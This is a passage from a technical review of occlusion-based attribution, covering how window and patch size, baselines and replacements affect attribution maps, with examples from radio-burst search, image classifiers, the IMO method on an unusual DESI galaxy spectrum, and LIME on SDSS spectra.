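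A flat window is a simple matched filter, which multiplies the data by a template of the expected signal, position by position, and adds up the products. The ideal template for a rectangular pulse is flat. For a bell-shaped pulse, the best flat window recovers 94.3% of the ideal signal-to-noise ratio, according to *Systematic performance of the ASKAP Fast Radio Burst search algorithm* (Qiu, Keane and colleagues, 2023). The wrong shape therefore reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by about 6% here, whereas a window four times too wide or too narrow reduces it by half in the model above.

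The window's shape matters much more when a signal has positive and negative parts, which cancel under a flat window, as in a − b. *Learning Patterns for Detection with Multiscale Scan Statistics* (2018) replaces the flat window with a chosen pattern and stretches it to different sizes. A pattern that is positive on one side and negative on the other could detect such a signal. Basic occlusion can't do this in a single measurement because it treats every position in the window the same way.

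Adámek and Armour prefer flat windows partly because they can build the sum for a long window from the sums for shorter ones. Occlusion has no such shortcut when the model has interactions.

### How closely to space the window sizes

A feature's width rarely matches a size on the list exactly. In the additive model, a well-aligned window achieves a fraction of the best possible ratio equal to

√(smaller width / larger width),

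where the two widths are those of the window and the feature. With sizes spaced by factors of four, the worst case is a feature halfway between two sizes in ratio terms. A feature 32 values wide, for example, is twice as wide as the window of 16 and half as wide as the window of 64. Both give √(1/2), or about 71% of the best ratio, a loss of 29%.

| Factor between sizes | Window sizes | Largest loss for widths from 1 to 1,024 |
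|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 (1, 2, 4, … 1,024) | 16% |
| 4 | 6 (1, 4, 16, … 1,024) | 29% |
| 16 | 3 (1, 16, 256) | 50% |

Using eleven window sizes instead of six nearly halves the largest loss, but the spacing in IMO looks reasonable for a method that has to run a network for every score. Its largest window, 1,024 values, is a more serious limit. A distortion that covers all 7,781 values of a DESI spectrum is 7.6 times as wide, so this window gives 36% of the best ratio. Adding a window of 4,096 would raise this to 73% and, with adjacent blocks, would need only two more runs per baseline, but more than half of the spliced spectrum could then come from the outlier.

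Images need more closely spaced window sizes. A square patch with sides of W pixels covers W² pixels, so its noise is s × W. If the feature is also square, the fraction of the best ratio is the smaller side divided by the larger, without the square root. Patch sides spaced by factors of four can therefore lose 50% of the best ratio, and keeping the loss to 29% requires factors of two.

The spacing between window widths affects how well search programs detect radio bursts. Qiu and colleagues compared FREDDA, which tries every width from 1 to 32 samples, with HEIMDALL, which tries only powers of two up to 32. HEIMDALL's sensitivity dips between the widths it tries, a pattern known as scalloping. FREDDA's response is smoother for wide pulses.

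Small losses still matter for faint signals. In simulations with bell-shaped pulses, Qiu and colleagues found that programs like FREDDA recover more than 85% of the signal over most of the range they tested, but they estimated that both programs would miss at least about 10% of bursts at the target sensitivity. Some of this loss comes from correcting the delay between radio frequencies, which is unrelated to the window's width.

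The losses above apply only when some window lines up with the feature. With adjacent blocks, as in the IMO pseudocode, a boundary can split the feature. If a boundary cuts the 64-value feature from the earlier table in half, the blocks of 64 on either side each contain only 32 of its values, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 4 to 2. W = 16 also gives 2, and no other size gives more. In the additive model, adjacent blocks with sizes spaced by factors of four can therefore lose up to 50% of the best ratio, compared with up to 29% when windows of those sizes are placed at every position.

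Adámek and Armour similarly find that, for radio pulses, the loss under the best alignment depends only on which widths the search includes, while the loss under the worst alignment depends mainly on the distance between neighbouring windows. If each window started a quarter of its length after the previous one, a feature as wide as the window would have at least seven eighths of its length inside some window, so the largest loss from misalignment would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

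### Searching for a signal of unknown width

Statisticians have studied windows of many sizes as scan statistics. The basic problem is a sequence of n noisy values in which some interval may have a raised average, but nobody knows where the interval is or how long it is. As Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains, the standard test computes

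(sum of the values in the interval) / √(length of the interval)

for every possible interval and takes the largest result. This is again the signal-to-noise ratio of a flat window. The scan statistic originally used a fixed window width, and statisticians later extended it because the right width is usually unknown.

The more places a search covers, the higher the largest peak that noise alone is likely to produce. Among n independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1, the highest is close to √(2 ln n). For windows of width w, it is close to √(2 ln(n/w)), because only about n/w windows fit side by side and overlapping windows give similar results. A feature has to exceed this level to stand out from the noise. The table applies the formula to a sequence of n = 7,781 values, the length of a DESI spectrum.

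| Feature width w | Highest peak from noise at W = w | Weakest detectable feature (d/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 2.6 | 0.16 |

The wide feature from the earlier example, with w = 64 and d/s = 0.5, is above its limit of 0.39. A search with W = 1 would be very unlikely to find it, because each of its positions has a ratio of only 0.5 and noise alone produces peaks of about 4.2. The narrow feature, with w = 4 and d/s = 2, is only just above its limit. Both features reach a ratio of 4 with the right window, but there are more noise peaks to distinguish the narrow one from.

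These limits are large-sample results, so the numbers are approximate, especially for wide features. Walther reports that, within that theory, no test can reliably detect signals below the limit and a suitable test detects those above it.

The limits stay the same when the searcher knows the width in advance. Trying every width therefore loses almost no detection power for large n, if the threshold depends on the width. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) showed that the ordinary scan, which applies one threshold to all widths, is optimal only for the shortest signals. *Optimal Inference with a Multidimensional Multiscale Statistic* (2018) describes the loss for signals that fill a fixed share of the data. The ordinary scan detects them only if they exceed √(2 ln n), though noise reaches that level only in the smallest windows.

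This is the best mathematical argument for trying several window sizes in occlusion. More sizes produce more false peaks, but in the statistical model these are a minor problem compared with using the wrong width. The argument does not account for the computation needed to run a neural network thousands more times.

The theory also supports moving wide windows in larger steps. Shifting both ends of a long interval by one position hardly changes its sum, so Walther's search places the ends on a grid that gets coarser as the intervals get longer. For n = 7,781, the formula gives a spacing of 19 positions for intervals of 64 to 127 values, and 417 for intervals of 1,024 to 2,047. These steps are about 30% and 40% of the shortest interval in each group, larger than the quarter-length stride suggested for IMO. Walther's search also tries several interval lengths within each group, while IMO uses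 one.

### Where the simple model breaks down

Real inputs rarely have independent noise. If neighbouring errors tend to go in the same direction, adding more positions averages out less of the noise. If the noise at every pair of positions has a correlation of 0.1, the wide feature's ratio at W = 64 falls from 4 to about 1.5, while its ratio at W = 1 stays at 0.5. The peak is still at W = 64, but the wide window's advantage is much smaller. Galaxy spectra are strongly correlated, so the table probably overstates how much wide windows gain by averaging out noise.

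Correlation between features also makes it less clear what hiding a block means. The user can fill the block with fixed baseline values or with values that are plausible given the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey note that these two definitions of a missing feature agree only when the features are independent. Choosing a window size doesn't determine which definition to use.

Nonlinear scores can change the result in either direction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that because deep networks are nonlinear, the number of features removed at once strongly affects an occlusion result. When the score is max(a, b), the additive formula predicts some signal at W = 1, but ordinary occlusion finds none.

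For log-probability, nonlinearity can make wide windows more useful than the additive model suggests. Suppose the baseline's latent code is at the centre of a bell curve, and each unusual value inserted into the spectrum moves the code by 0.05 in the same direction. The log-probability falls by half the squared distance from the centre, so inserting k values lowers it by (0.05k)²/2. One value scores 0.00125, and 64 values together score 5.12, which is 64 times the sum of their separate scores. A broad oddity could therefore be almost invisible at W = 1 even without noise. If half the values moved the code in the opposite direction, the wide window would score zero.

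The thresholds from scan statistics are more fragile than the signal-to-noise formula because they depend on how often noise produces extreme values. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) proves that the standard multiscale thresholds can fail when the noise has only slightly heavier tails than a bell curve. Occlusion scores come from a neural network, and there is no general reason to expect their noise to follow a bell curve. Critics have also found that width-dependent thresholds can lose too much power to detect short signals even in samples with bell-curve noise, a problem that *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) tries to correct.

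The model also assumes that scores are equally reliable at every window size. But errors from off-distribution inputs may not behave like random noise, and for inverse occlusion they probably grow with the window, so the most reliable window may be narrower than the feature.

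## Image experiments that vary the patch size

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested how patch size changes occlusion maps for a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. Water and mountain shadows both usually look dark in these images, so it is useful to know which parts of a scene the network relies on.

The network is a U-Net, a common design for labelling every pixel of an image, here as water or background. Schlegel and Hänsch trained and tested it on about 450 hand-labelled images, each 512 pixels square, from Sen1Floods11, a dataset that covers eleven floods. They occluded patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels. At each size they tried half-overlapping squares, non-overlapping squares, and superpixels, which are irregular segments that follow the edges in an image. For this comparison they filled every patch with the average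 brightness of the background.

Because a U-Net gives a probability for every pixel, "Multiscale Occlusion" reduces the change in output to one number. It takes the pixels that the network labelled as water, leaves out any under the patch, and averages the fall in water probability over the rest. The score measures how much a patch influences the prediction of water elsewhere in the image.

Larger patches got larger scores, as one would expect when more of the image is covered. They also gave coarser maps. Without overlap, a scene gets only 16 scores from 128-pixel squares, compared with 4,096 from 8-pixel squares. If a large square contains a narrow river, its single score mixes the effect of the river with that of the land on both banks. Superpixels reduced this mixing, especially when they were about as large as the features in the image.

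Schlegel and Hänsch reached these conclusions by looking at the maps, and illustrate the conclusions with ten images. They prefer smaller or better-fitting patches because the maps show more detail, but a more detailed map is not necessarily more accurate. They tested how faithfully the maps reflect the network only with 32-pixel patches, so they didn't measure which of the three sizes gives the most faithful maps. Their text says that the 32-pixel patches didn't overlap, while the figure captions say that they did.

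The scoring rule also makes patch sizes harder to compare. The score excludes the pixels under a patch, so a larger patch can leave fewer water pixels to average over. In a scene with one small pond, a 128-pixel square could cover all the water and have no score.

### A tennis ball of known size

In an older experiment, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, put a tennis ball on a black image 224 pixels square. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one version and 84 in the other. They then moved patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over both images.

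For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the patch. Much of this growth is the blur that any centred window produces. A 5-pixel patch touches the ball from positions spanning about 23 pixels, and a 53-pixel patch from positions spanning about 71. The larger region correctly shows where a patch of that size overlaps the ball, but a reader who mistakes it for the ball's outline could think the ball is almost four times as wide as it is.

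The maps for the large ball were blank with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels, so a user who tried only those sizes would find no sign that the ball mattered, although it was the only thing in the picture. Even the 29-pixel patch hides only about 15% of the ball, and the classifier still recognised the ball from the rest of it. The plateau in the first section disappeared from the W = 1 map for the same reason.

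Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the maps change with patch size on 1,735 photographs. They used two ordinary classifiers and two robust ones, which were trained to resist small pixel changes designed to mislead them. For each photograph, they compared the map for a 29-pixel patch with the maps for the other four sizes, and the map for a 53-pixel patch with those for 52 and 54 pixels. The table gives the average structural similarity between the maps, which equals 1 for identical images.

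| Classifier | 29 px compared with 5, 17, 41 and 53 px | 53 px compared with 52 and 54 px |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The 0.82 for ResNet-50 may partly reflect nearly blank maps, which count as similar to each other although they don't explain the classification. For one photograph of a large white fence, the map stayed almost blank even with a 53-pixel patch.

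Some of the disagreement may also come from how the researchers drew the maps. By their description, they kept the patch inside the image, moved it 3 pixels at a time and stretched the resulting grid of scores to the full size of the image. The grid is 74 positions wide for a 5-pixel patch but only 58 for a 53-pixel patch. Stretching hardly moves anything for the 5-pixel patch, but for the 53-pixel patch it moves a feature 60 pixels from the centre about 17 pixels further out. Even enlarging the patch from 53 to 54 pixels shrinks the grid from 58 positions to 57. Placing each score at the true centre of its patch would avoid this problem.

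Their accuracy tests do not identify a best patch size either. In the insertion test, they added pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. A good map should make the probability of the correct class rise quickly. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in the same order, and the probability should fall quickly. For GoogLeNet, patches of 52 to 54 pixels had an average insertion score of 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the full range from 5 to 53 pixels (higher is better). Their deletion score was slightly worse, at 0.16 compared with 0.15 (lower is better). The ordinary ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, so the patch size that looks best could depend on the test.

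Earlier researchers had mostly judged patch size by eye. Ancona and colleagues compared maps of one picture at several patch sizes and noted that only the maps made with bigger patches focused on the main subject. In another early comparison, researchers explained the class "tiger cat" with masks of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels and chose 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That is a sensible way to choose a figure for a paper, but smoothness is weak evidence that a map describes the model correctly.

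### What goes into the patch

The effect of a patch also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch compared five replacements on the flood images, all with 32-pixel patches:

- the lowest value in the image channel;
- the average value of the background;
- a random value typical of the area around the patch;
- a patch from another image;
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

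A radar image has no neutral brightness for filling patches, because the lowest value looks like water and the average background looks like land. When Schlegel and Hänsch filled patches with the lowest value, the maps assigned most of the relevance to the background in every type of scene. They then tested the maps by deleting regions from the most to the least relevant and measuring the overlap between predicted and real water with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The score stayed near 0.8 for much of the test and dropped sharply only once the deletion reached the water. The regions ranked highest were therefore not the ones that most affected the network's predictions.

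The average background gave better maps in scenes with only tiny spots of water than in scenes with narrow rivers. In the scenes with tiny spots, the maps ranked the water first, and deleting the top 10% of regions cut the Dice score to about 0.3. In the river scenes, the maps ranked the background first and failed in much the same way as those for the lowest value.

Shuffling the pixels keeps their brightness but destroys their arrangement. The resulting maps mainly highlighted shorelines. Shuffling changed little on open water, but a river narrower than the patch lost its shape completely because its pixels mixed with those of the land. Patch size therefore partly determines which features shuffling can destroy. An 8-pixel patch would leave much of a 20-pixel-wide river recognisable, but Schlegel and Hänsch did not combine shuffling with other patch sizes.

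Their size comparison has the same limitation, since it used only the average background. A 128-pixel patch of that value hides much of the scene but also adds a large block of artificial land, and either effect could explain its higher scores.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how reliably classifiers respond to occluded photographs. They hid a growing share of each image's superpixels in random order and averaged the probability the classifier still assigned to its original prediction. A high average suggests the classifier can still use what remains visible. They varied the classifier, the content that replaced the hidden superpixels, and the superpixels' shape and number.

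The choice of replacement affected this average most, with a typical spread of 0.188. The number of superpixels, and therefore their size, came second at 0.074, followed by the classifier at 0.055 and the shape of the superpixels at 0.037.

The best superpixel size depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. Simple replacements, such as the average colour, disrupted the classifier less when they covered a few large superpixels than when they covered many small ones. The reverse was true for inpainting, which fills a gap with plausible content, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. These comparisons hid the same share of the image at each size. In ordinary occlusion, a larger patch also hides more of the image, so the result doesn't show that one large grey square disrupts the classifier less than one small one.

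Patches from other training images made the classifiers much less reliable, although every patch came from a real photograph. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the patches and the rest of the picture. IMO also inserts real data, so its spliced spectra could have the same problem.

The same patch can also disrupt one classifier but not another. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training. When constant-coloured patches covered much of the image, one version's predictions became uncertain, while the other's often stayed confident because it had learned during training to ignore such patches.

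### Choices that matter more than the formula

These choices also affect the tests used to compare explanations. Blücher and colleagues ranked the same attribution methods under 40 combinations of replacement, number of superpixels and classifier. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential pixels first and 23 when they removed the least influential first. The number of superpixels was the design choice that best predicted the ranking. Using such a test to choose a patch size would therefore be somewhat circular, because the test itself uses a patch size.

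The symmetric relevance gain is the difference between the results of running the test in both directions. It is higher for better explanations and zero for random ones. Using it reduced the number of rankings to 7.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used the same measure to compare more than 300 variants of occlusion on 1,000 photographs. They found that the formula for turning outputs into scores made little difference, and that how they divided the image and which pieces they hid together mattered more. Hiding one piece at a time gave an average gain of 13.3%, while hiding random combinations thousands of times gave about 25%. With one of the formulas, switching from a square grid to superpixels and giving each pixel its own score raised the average from 15.9% to 18.8%.

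They always divided the image into about 49 pieces, so the squares were 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Their results show that the shape of the pieces matters, but they can't show which size is best.

Both studies also compared hiding one piece with showing only one piece, a form of inverse occlusion, and got opposite results. Pihlgren and Främling got a gain of 14.9% from showing one piece against a plain colour, slightly above the 13.3% from hiding one. Blücher and colleagues, who used inpainting and 25 superpixels, got 0.25 from showing one piece and 0.33 from hiding one. These results suggest that inverse occlusion has no general advantage on photographs. They are weak evidence about IMO, because neither study inserted pieces into a typical image the way IMO inserts them into a typical spectrum.

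### Why the sizes disagree

Two maps of the same image may differ because they measure different things, like the W = 1 and W = 4 maps in the worked example. They may also differ because a large patch produces an off-distribution input, or because the model reacts erratically to any small change. In those cases, adding more sizes could just add more misleading maps.

The tennis ball is the clearest example of patches of different sizes testing different things. When the ball was large, patches of up to 29 pixels barely changed the output anywhere in the image, so the patch itself clearly didn't confuse the classifier. These small patches failed to identify the ball because they left most of it visible. This explanation is convincing for a ball on a black background, but photographs are more complicated.

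Ancona and colleagues tested the same idea quantitatively. They scored each feature by removing it alone, added up the scores of n randomly chosen features, and compared the sum with the change in the model's output when they removed all n together. They repeated this for many values of n, on images and on text. The sum generally matched the change less closely as n grew, so single-feature scores became a poorer guide to the effect of larger removals. For one text classifier that behaved almost linearly, and so had few interactions between features, the match stayed close to perfect for nearly every n.

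This result would be expected if different sizes measure different things. However, removing more features also makes the input less like the training data, so the test can't rule out off-distribution effects. The removed features were also scattered at random, whereas an occlusion patch removes neighbouring pixels, which often carry the same information.

Instability probably explains less of the disagreement. In the table above, changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps much more similar than changing it by 12 or 24. Robust training made the maps steadier for one-pixel changes but did not consistently help with large ones. Bansal and colleagues point out that the robust classifiers had learned to resist changes to individual pixels, not whole patches, so they could still be unstable when a patch covers part of the image.

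Shifting the patches slightly, adding faint noise to the image or retraining the network from a different random start would directly test whether the maps are unstable. If the maps for two patch sizes differ no more than repeated maps for one size, there is little reason to interpret the difference.

Off-distribution effects are harder to separate from real ones. The most practical test is to run every patch size with several replacements, such as an average colour, a blurred copy and inpainting. A difference between sizes that appears with only one replacement is probably an artefact. Schlegel and Hänsch varied the size and the replacement separately.

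Researchers can also keep the patch size fixed and correct for unfamiliar inputs, as *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) did with 50-pixel patches. In a picture with several unicycles, ordinary occlusion marked one and the corrected version marked them all. Patch size can't explain this difference because both versions used the same size. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show how much of the disagreement between sizes remains after the correction.

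Another option is to train the classifier on images with occluded patches, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. Blücher and colleagues note that this needs a lot of computation. It also changes the model, so the resulting maps may not explain the original one.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses pictures of synthetic birds from which researchers can remove a single part, such as the beak. This shows how losing the part changes the model's output, without adding a grey square to the picture. Researchers could compare that change with occlusion scores at several patch sizes to see which sizes come closest, and they would know the exact size of the part.

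Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, developed a test that isolates the blur caused by large patches. They arranged four photographs in a square and altered the classifier so that only one photograph could affect a given output. Any credit occlusion gives to the other three is therefore an error, caused mostly by patches that cross a border. Occlusion did well with 16-pixel patches on the image. It did slightly worse on the network's later layers, where the patches overlapped relatively more of the neighbouring photographs. They did not vary the patch size on the image, but their test would suit that experiment well.

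### When one size is enough

A single patch size can be enough when the user already knows the object's size, as with the heartbeat spike in the first section. The signal-to-noise argument supports a patch of about that size. Chen and colleagues did something similar for electrical signals, using a 64-sample window that lasts exactly one cycle of a 50-hertz supply recorded at 3,200 samples a second.

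Some images, such as microscope slides at one magnification, also have a fixed scale, so cells of a given type are all roughly the same number of pixels wide. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that large masks can remove several features at once and that small ones can amplify noise. A mask about the size of the cell should reduce both problems. The paper also recommends blurring or inpainting the hidden tissue, because real slides don't contain blocks of solid colour.

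In ordinary photographs, the patch size has to change from image to image, because the same ball can be 19 pixels wide in one and 84 in another. If someone has drawn a box around each object, the box gives the right patch size.

Making the patch a fixed fraction of the image's width is simpler but less reliable. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) tests classifiers on images from 256 to 8,192 pixels wide and always makes the occlusion patch a seventh as wide as the image, so the patch grows from about 37 pixels to 1,170. That makes sense if the object grows with the image, but a larger microscope scan usually contains more cells of the same size.

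Even a patch that fits the object perfectly may not fit the feature that the model uses. In Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a car, for example, a patch the size of the car would not have shown that the wheel mattered most. A user who wants to know which part of the object matters also needs a smaller patch.

Trying a few patch sizes is often practical. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports using patches of 3, 17 and 65 pixels, centred on every pixel in turn. This took about two hours per image for 60 versions of a model, or about two minutes per image for each version. The two-hour total was too slow for part of the planned analysis.

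## Evidence from unusual galaxy spectra

Shen and Melchior tested IMO on a galaxy spectrum with both a very broad fault and a narrow oddity. The spectrum is outlier 4 in the catalogue of Liang and colleagues, whose model ranks it fourth least probable of about 250,000 DESI galaxies. If window size matters as much as the mathematics suggests, small and large windows should reveal different features of this spectrum.

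### A broad fault and a split line

The broad oddity is a calibration fault. Each DESI spectrograph splits light into blue, red and near-infrared ranges and records each in a separate channel, called an arm. Software calibrates the three recordings and joins them near 5,800 Å and 7,600 Å. In outlier 4, the brightness drops suddenly at the edge of the blue arm, then keeps falling towards the blue end and becomes negative. A galaxy's brightness can't be negative, so a long stretch of negative values must come from the instrument or the software. The blue arm supplies about 2,750 of the 7,781 values, or roughly the left third of the spectrum.

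Faults like this are common among unusual DESI spectra. Torres-Gomez, Suárez-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Spectroscopic Data Reduction Pipelines Using Artificial Intelligence*, searched 58 million spectra for isolated cases and inspected 391 of them by eye. About 67% had a recognisable fault, but only about 4% carried a warning from the standard software. The most common fault was a step in brightness where two arms join. Others had negative brightness across much of the blue arm, which can happen when the software subtracts too much night-sky glow. Some had false narrow peaks in the near-infrared arm, so even instrumental faults vary greatly in width.

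The narrow oddity in outlier 4 is a set of double-peaked emission lines. Hot gas in a galaxy glows at particular wavelengths, and each normally appears as one narrow peak, or line. Motion towards Earth shifts the gas's light to shorter wavelengths, and motion away shifts it to longer ones. If a galaxy has two large bodies of gas moving at different speeds, each line can split in two. The split in outlier 4 is clearest in hydrogen's Hα line, which the galaxy's redshift of 0.32 has moved to about 8,665 Å. At that wavelength, a speed difference of 300 kilometres per second, for example, would put the peaks 11 positions apart.

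Liang and colleagues found double-peaked narrow lines in nine of their top 200 outliers. Such lines can come from gas flowing out of the centre of a galaxy, from a rotating disc, or from two feeding black holes in a merger. Images of two of the nine galaxies show a merger. The other seven, including outlier 4, look undisturbed, which makes them candidates for a close pair of black holes late in a merger. IMO can show where the spectrum is unusual, but not which of these causes produced the lines.

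However, double peaks are not especially rare. *The largest sample of AGN outflows in dwarf galaxies using DESI DR1* (2026) reports more than 10,000 galaxies with double-peaked oxygen lines in a later, much larger set of DESI data. The split lines alone probably wouldn't make outlier 4 the fourth strangest galaxy in its sample, so a useful explanation should also show the calibration fault.

### What each window size showed

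Shen and Melchior plotted a separate IMO map for each of their six window sizes. The table lists the main features they describe.

| W | What stood out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two peaks, one on each side of Hα's normal position |
| 4 | The same two peaks |
| 16 | The sudden jump at the edge of the blue arm |
| 64 | The same jump |
| 256 and 1,024 | The gradual drop towards the blue end |

The small windows probably separate the two peaks because they can cover one at a time. An ordinary galaxy has most of its Hα light at the centre of the line, so inserting a value from either peak of outlier 4 adds more light beside the centre than is typical, and the log-probability falls. A window of 64 values can cover the whole Hα line and the nitrogen lines on both sides, so it can't show which part of the group is odd.

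The gradual drop covers thousands of values, and the effect of each one is probably too small to see at W = 1. If Shen and Melchior used adjacent blocks, as in their pseudocode, the blue arm spans fewer than three blocks of 1,024 values. The map for W = 1,024 could then show the drop only as two or three coarse steps, while the map for W = 256 would have about eleven.

These maps are the paper's best evidence for using several window sizes, because the spectrum, model and method stay the same while the window size changes. A user who had chosen only W = 4 would have seen the double peak clearly but could have missed the drop, and choosing only W = 1,024 would have caused the opposite problem.

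A segment from the faulty arm is much dimmer than the baseline around it, so some of the score for the largest windows could come from the artificial steps at the windows' edges. This matters less for locating the fault, since the fault causes the dimness, but it makes the size of the score a poor measure of how much the fault contributed.

Shen and Melchior report that the region around Hα gets the highest IMO score. If the published scores are effects per value, as in the pseudocode, they favour narrow features, so the split line may not have done more than the calibration fault to make the spectrum improbable.

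### Comparison with other methods

Shen and Melchior also explained outlier 4 with five existing attribution methods.

| Method | How it works | Calibration fault | Emission lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Measures the effect of a tiny change in each value | Mostly missed | Found |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients along a straight path from an all-zero spectrum to the input | Mostly missed | Found |
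| Expected gradients | Averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data | Mostly missed | Found, with the least noise |
| Single-value ablation | Sets one value at a time to zero | Found the jump but missed the drop | Found the double peak |
| Standard occlusion, W = 64 | Replaces 64 adjacent values of the input with a baseline | Not prominent | Found the region but not the two peaks |
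| IMO, six window sizes | Inserts segments of the input into typical spectra | Found the jump and the drop | Found the double peak |

Every method responded to the emission lines, so finding them is not much of an advantage for IMO. The gradient methods gave negative scores on both sides of Hα, which means reducing the light there would make the spectrum less unusual. IMO's clearest advantage is that it alone showed the gradual drop in the blue arm.

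Standard occlusion missed the calibration fault, but IMO's map at the same window size, W = 64, did show the jump. The difference must therefore come from something else, such as the direction of the replacement or the choice of baseline. Shen and Melchior use the standard occlusion result to show how a single window size can miss the fault, and this comparison weakens that example.

The comparison between IMO at W = 1 and single-value ablation has a similar problem. Both change one value at a time, and IMO gave much more distinct peaks. Shen and Melchior call this "a clear demonstration of the benefit" of inverting occlusion. However, their figure labels the ablation baseline as zero, while IMO uses reconstructed spectra of real galaxies. The two methods therefore differ in both direction and baseline, and we can't tell from this result which difference made the map clearer.

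Zero is a particularly poor baseline for outlier 4. Where the fault has pushed the brightness close to zero, replacing it with zero changes almost nothing, so ablation would give a low score even if the model were sensitive to that value. Shen and Melchior describe an all-zero baseline as inappropriate for these spectra. The least noisy gradient method was the one that averages over real spectra, which suggests that better baselines may also explain part of IMO's advantage. Running ablation and standard occlusion with IMO's baselines would test this.

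### How far one spectrum can take the argument

The paper presents results for only one spectrum, which the researchers chose because it has both broad and narrow oddities. A catalogue they co-wrote had already described those oddities, so they knew where a good map should be high. They judged the maps by eye and did not score their accuracy numerically. This is reasonable for a short paper introducing a method, but it can't show how often IMO works or how often it marks ordinary regions.

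Explanations that match expert knowledge can also mislead. *Illusion of Explainability* (Tahiliani, Mathur and Agrawal, 2026) applied three attribution methods to a model that identifies crops from satellite images. The methods broadly agreed with one another and with expert knowledge of vegetation. Yet a wavelength band could get a high score and still be replaceable, because other bands carried much of the same information. The double peak in outlier 4 appears in several emission lines, so the spectrum might still look unusual if Hα were normal, even though Hα has a high score.

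A larger check would be fairly easy to start, because Shen and Melchior released the code, data and models to make similar figures for all 200 outliers in the catalogue. The descriptions by Liang and colleagues could serve as rough reference answers. The last column below is a prediction from the width of each feature, not a published result.

| Outliers | What Liang and colleagues found | Windows that should respond most |
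|---|---|---|
| 43, 51, 91, 107, 125, 133, 135, 191 | Double-peaked narrow lines | Small |
| 151 | A triple-peaked narrow line | Small |
| 111 | Lines skewed towards the blue by fast-moving gas | Small or medium |
| 10, 31 | Missing or badly aligned spectrograph arms | Large, with medium windows at any jump |
| 8, 12, 21, 53 | Light from two stars in one spectrum | Large |

If the small windows marked the split lines in most of the first eight spectra, that would be much better evidence than another detailed look at outlier 4. The broad cases would be harder to judge. For example, the four pairs of stars are not galaxies, so they may differ from IMO's galaxy baselines at every width.

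No independent group appears to have published a test of IMO on other spectra, though Melchior included the method in a talk on outlier detection. The closest comparison is a study that explains unusual galaxies with a different method and doesn't cite IMO.

### LIME and the choice of segment size

*Interpreting the detection of anomalies in SDSS spectra* (Ortiz and Boquien, 2025) uses 728,133 galaxy spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), each with 3,773 values spaced 1 Å apart. It trains an autoencoder on the spectra and measures the reconstruction error for each one. Its explanations therefore concern reconstruction errors, whereas IMO explains an improbable latent code.

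They used LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. Their version works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrum into N segments.
2. Choose some segments at random and multiply their brightness by 0.9.
3. Run the altered spectrum through the model and record its anomaly score.
4. Repeat this to get 5,000 altered spectra.
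5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the anomaly score from which segments were left unchanged.

The formula is

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N,

where z is 1 for an unchanged segment and 0 for a dimmed one. The fit gives more importance to altered spectra that remain close to the original. Each weight w is the attribution for one segment. Occlusion measures the effect of each block separately, but LIME estimates all the weights together from thousands of random combinations.

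LIME raises the same problem as choosing W, because the user has to choose N before running it. Ortiz and Boquien compared three settings on one spectrum with an unusual continuum (the smooth light between the spectral lines).

| Equal segments | Values in each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | About 343 | Weight spread over broad regions, without isolating specific features |
| 111 | About 34 | A clearer and more meaningful map |
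| 943 | About 4 | A noisy map with less structure |

They also used a clustering algorithm that adapts the segments to the shape of the spectrum. With a requested maximum of 111 segments, it produced 54, and the map captured the unusual continuum. With a requested maximum of 943, it actually produced 1,058, and the map was very noisy.

Ortiz and Boquien favour an intermediate number of segments. Large segments can combine an emission line with the continuum around it, while very small ones can be narrower than the instrument can resolve. More segments also require more altered spectra, because the linear formula has more weights to estimate.

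Too few altered spectra may explain much of the noise. With 5,000 altered spectra, LIME has about 455 for each weight when there are 11 segments, 45 when there are 111, but only 5 when there are 943. In a separate test with 77 segments, Ortiz and Boquien got noisy weights from 100 altered spectra and a stable map from 5,000, or about 65 per weight. Matching that ratio with 943 segments would take about 61,000. They used the same number of altered spectra when they varied the number of segments, so their comparison can't separate the effect of small segments from that of too little sampling.

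The extra sampling looks practical for a few hundred outliers, though it would be slow for millions of galaxies. One explanation took about 0.82 seconds on a single processor core. If the time grows in proportion to the number of altered spectra, an explanation using 61,000 would take about 10 seconds.

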